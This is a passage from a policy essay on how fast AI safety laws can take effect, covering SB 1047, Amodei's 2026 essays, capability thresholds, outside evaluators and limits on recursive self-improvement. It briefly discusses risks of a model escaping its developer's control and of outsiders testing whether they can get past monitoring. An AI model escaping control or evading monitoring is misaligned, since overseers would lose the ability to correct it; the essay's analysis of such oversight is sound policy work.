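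People on both sides can therefore support laws that produce evidence. They still disagree about how much evidence a binding limit should require, and about whether a company must show that its model is safe or a government must show that the model is dangerous.

### Whether events vindicated waiting

By June 2026 Amodei had decided that transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that laws drafted in 2023 and 2024 would probably have created pointless work while missing the most important dangers, so he thinks transparency laws were the right first step. But he now considers the risks "clearly here" and thinks frontier models should have to pass safety tests, as aircraft do. He also worries that governments' first actions are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

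His best evidence for having waited comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. When the company gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, he writes, requirements that mattered very little could take 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A company can correct such a list much more easily than a legislature can. The Hugging Face incident supports him, because in 2023 and 2024 many people expected the main danger to come after a model's release.

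However, SB 1047 already contained much of what Amodei asked for in 2026. The essay proposes outside testing of models above a certain amount of computing power, strong security for model weights, and quick reporting of incidents. SB 1047 also had a size threshold, outside checks, security requirements and incident reports, and it would have created a board to keep its definitions current. The essay's main additions are a government power to block dangerous models and a list of four dangers to test for: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

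Over two years, people learned a lot about what to test and much less about what kind of institution they needed. California could have created the institution in 2024 and let it write the tests later, as Congress did for aircraft in 1926. That might not have prevented the harm seen so far, because SB 1047's central duty concerned disasters costing at least $500 million, and the break-in at Hugging Face was probably far too small to count. But a regulator with two years' practice would have been better prepared for 2026.

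Amodei's essay therefore supports waiting to write detailed requirements, but also shows the drawback of waiting to build the means to enforce them. He has an interest in both judgements, since he runs a company that the early rules would have bound. He was also less committed to waiting at the time than the essay might suggest. In August 2024 he told Newsom that the benefits of an amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

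Newsom also changed course. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September he revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The recommendations that followed in November would require independent tests throughout training and deployment and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly. If he signs a law in autumn 2027, it will normally take effect in January 2028, three years after SB 1047 would have.

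In June, Amodei also wrote that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves" with measures against dangers more like those of nuclear materials than those of aircraft, though he said the time for them might come fairly soon. Five months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asked for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human help.

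### How long a law takes

Legislators need time to pass a law, and companies and regulators need more time to prepare for it. The totals vary a great deal.

| Law | First proposed | Passed | Main duties start | Months from proposal to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk uses | April 2021 | 2024 | December 2027 | 80 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
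| US SAFE AI Act | December 2026 (draft) | Not passed | 18 months after passage, for most measures | At least 18 |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Rules for AI built into products such as machinery will start later, in August 2028.

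ChatGPT appeared halfway through the EU's negotiations, so legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models. They agreed on those rules in December 2023. Companies had to follow them from August 2025, and the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026.

SB 53 was quick because it required little that companies were not already doing. Most of them had a published safety plan, so they needed no new technical standards. A law that involves defining a dangerous model, hiring people to test it and defending the rules in court should be expected to take longer.

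The SAFE AI Act is closer to that kind of law. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, prefer it to its two main rivals but say its biggest problem is the 18-month delay before most of its measures start. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028. At the pace of its last two Mythos releases, Anthropic would release about eight more versions in the meantime.

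The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency halting orders, which helps when somebody has already found a danger. But until the evaluators are in place, the Secretary would depend mostly on what companies chose to reveal and on the few outside groups with access to their models.

Some of the delay is avoidable. Duties to report incidents or secure model weights don't have to wait for test standards, so Congress could start them within weeks. Where the delay is unavoidable, companies and governments can make their stage-gated plans depend less on good timing.

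### Setting thresholds well below the danger

The simplest way to repair a threshold plan is to require safeguards while a model is still clearly short of the dangerous capability. This gives people time to finish the safeguards and makes it less important to recognise exactly when a model reaches it.

The margin has to be large enough to cover the lead time, and how much time it provides depends on the speed of progress:

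months gained = 12 × log(margin) ÷ log(growth per year)

Anthropic's first policy aimed for a margin of about six times in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with improvements in method. That margin lasts about nine months if effective computing power grows tenfold a year, but less than five months if it grows a hundredfold. Anthropic spent at least seven months on its ASL-3 safeguards, so the margin would have been enough only at the slower rate.

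A law with an 18-month lead time would need a margin of about 32 times at the slower rate and 1,000 times at the faster one. The main drawback is that a threshold that low would cover a great many harmless models. Ball's objection applies directly, since he thinks governments should have reasonable assurance that a policy's benefits justify its expense. Developers also cannot measure the margin well, as Anthropic found.

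Anthropic took almost the opposite approach in a draft bill it offered to members of Congress in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

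Once a risk is imminent, little time remains between the warning and the harm. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic promised to revise the bill after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

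There is a reasonable case for requiring officials to meet a high standard before they can ban a product, since they might misuse the power against companies they dislike. In his June essay, Amodei asks for protection against political favouritism. But a law can have more than one threshold. It could require extra testing and security at a low level of capability, and let officials block a product only on stronger evidence.

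### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards because they could not show that a model was below a threshold. A law could require all developers to apply safeguards unless they can show that their model falls short of the dangerous capability, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe. This would address the problem of recognising when a stage has been reached, because ambiguous test results would lead to more protection instead of more argument.

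It also produces false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and developers cannot rule out danger for those 10 or for 30 of the harmless ones. They would then put safeguards on 40 models, of which 10 need them. This is worthwhile if each useful set of safeguards prevents harm worth more than four times the cost of one set. The benefit could easily be that large for a classifier that blocks questions about viruses, but this is much less certain for a year's halt in development. People who have to act on the alarms may also stop cooperating if three out of four are false.

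The proportion of false alarms also rises when tests become too easy. Once every new model passes the standard biology questions, "cannot rule out" applies to all of them and no longer helps anyone decide which need the most attention. The rule therefore needs funding for better tests and someone with the authority to lift safeguards that those tests show are unnecessary.

### Preparing safeguards one stage ahead

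A developer could also promise not to train models at one stage until it had specified and tested the safeguards for the next. Most of the time it takes to develop the safeguards would then pass before anyone needed them. Under such a promise, Anthropic would have had to work out the ASL-4 safeguards before training models that needed ASL-3. Instead, most of ASL-4 was still unwritten when Anthropic rewrote its policy.

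Trying out safeguards is as important as writing them down. Cryptographers tested quantum-safe methods before any emergency had begun, so they could replace the ones that failed. AI developers could similarly run a current model under the next stage's security rules for a few weeks, and let outsiders try to steal a harmless file or get past the monitoring.

This repair would also reveal early which safeguards a company cannot build alone. If Anthropic had established in 2023 that it could not keep out the most capable state hackers, governments would have had three more years to help, or to decide that no company should build models that need such security.

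The main objection to designing safeguards early is that the next stage may not look the way people expect. Amodei's experience with long lists of requirements is a reason not to specify too much. A commentary in Lawfare warns that bills often treat AI as a static technology and that their definitions may not cover later models. These are good reasons to keep early designs out of statutes, but weaker reasons not to make the designs, since an engineer can revise a specification in an afternoon.

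The burden is modest compared with that of a pause, but safety staff would have to spend time on models that don't exist yet while current ones still had problems. A sensible plan would focus on safeguards useful against many dangers, such as protecting model weights and monitoring AI agents.

### Start dates that apply unless someone relaxes them

People who defer safeguards often fail to act when the agreed moment comes. A law can reduce this problem by making the safeguard start automatically on a set date, even if everyone is too busy or too divided to decide. A regulator could still relax it, but only by publishing evidence that it was unnecessary.

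A better 2004 law on commercial spaceflight would have required the FAA to draft basic rules during the learning period that would take effect when it ended. Congress could still have postponed them, but it would have had to block finished rules instead of just continuing without any.

The EU AI Act's automatic start date forced a public debate over delaying its high-risk rules but did not prevent the delay. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026 unless lawmakers acted. In July 2025, executives of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission proposed a delay that November, and the Parliament and the member states approved one before the deadline.

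The companies also had a fair complaint, because they could not follow unfinished technical standards. A start date is a poor safeguard if the regulator is not ready for it. One solution is a simple fallback, such as an outside audit or a limit on who can use the model, that applies until the detailed standard is finished. That would also weaken the incentive to delay the standard.

An automatic rule can stay in force after the danger it addresses has faded, as parts of the Locomotive Act did. To reduce that risk, a regulator should have to confirm the rule every two years or so, using current evidence, and should be able to relax it without waiting for a legislature.

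### Outside judges with inside access

Most company plans let the developer judge its own models. Outside evaluators can make those judgements more honest, but only if they can see the unreleased models and internal data the judgements depend on. These evaluators can help recognise when a stage has been reached and, if they also have legal authority, help get someone to act.

The three main bills in Congress differ on who would test AI models. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing, while the FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations. MONITOR would also require approval before a company released an advanced model. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

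That condition is not enough to make an evaluator independent. If developers choose whom to hire, an evaluator with a reputation for leniency will get more work, even if nobody pays for a particular verdict. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee shared by all developers.

Voluntary access has a different weakness, because companies decide how much to give. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei now wants the law to require them. In September 2026, organisations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute argued in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency goes "only as far as tech companies will allow" and that audits must be mandatory and independent. The campaign group ARI (2026) published the letter.

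Inside access is risky for companies because each additional person with access to model weights or research plans might leak them. METR's reviews show how much a company may want to redact. Qualified people are also scarce, and they often move between AI developers and outside oversight. After helping write Carnegie's guide to SB 53, one person went to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives incident reports, while Ball has gone to OpenAI. These moves spread expertise, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to anger it.

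Companies would also face repeated tests if every state appointed its own judges. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing, and calls for a single federal law that overrides the states. All three bills instead let states keep stronger rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". States could avoid much of the duplication by accepting the same federal test results, even if they set different limits.

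### Limiting the pace of development

The other repairs mostly help people build or apply safeguards sooner. Limiting the pace of AI development lengthens the warning gap instead, so that slower institutions can keep up. Amodei, Newsom and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act proposed some version of this in November and December 2026.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, require companies to keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development, and to maintain a set level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Newsom's recommendations include a cap on recursive self-improvement.

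Capabilities are what matter, but they are hard to measure, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic showed. Inputs such as computing power are easier to count, but limiting them restrains only part of the progress. If a company may double its computing power each year and its methods become three times as efficient over the same period, its effective computing power grows sixfold. AI that automates research would speed up these efficiency gains, which the limit does not cover.

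A requirement for human oversight avoids some of this difficulty, because an evaluator can check whether people review experiments and approve new training runs. But approval could become a formality, as supervision did for many drivers using Autopilot. The regulator would have to specify what a person must understand before approving a run, and how long that should take.

Some critics think there is no need for limits. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who accuses the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa adds that AI writing more code shows only that it is helpful. Others doubt that limits would work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* supports the warning but argues that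 Anthropic has understated the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology.

Competition is the hardest barrier. A limit in one country could let developers elsewhere catch up, and a limit on everyone could protect whichever company is ahead. Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He proposes slowing down with other democracies, seeking a safety agreement with China, and keeping export controls on advanced chips. China might see little reason to accept a limit while those controls hold it back.

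How much a limit delays AI's benefits depends on how it works. A cap that slowed every use of AI would delay new medicines as well as new dangers. A limit on automated AI research would still let companies sell existing models and improve them with people in charge, so it would delay fewer benefits in the short run and could still prevent the fastest acceleration.

Unless the pacing powers are moved into the part of the SAFE AI Act that takes effect immediately, CAISI could not use them until mid-2028 at the earliest. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. If that forecast is right, the law would come too late to give institutions the extra time it is meant to provide.
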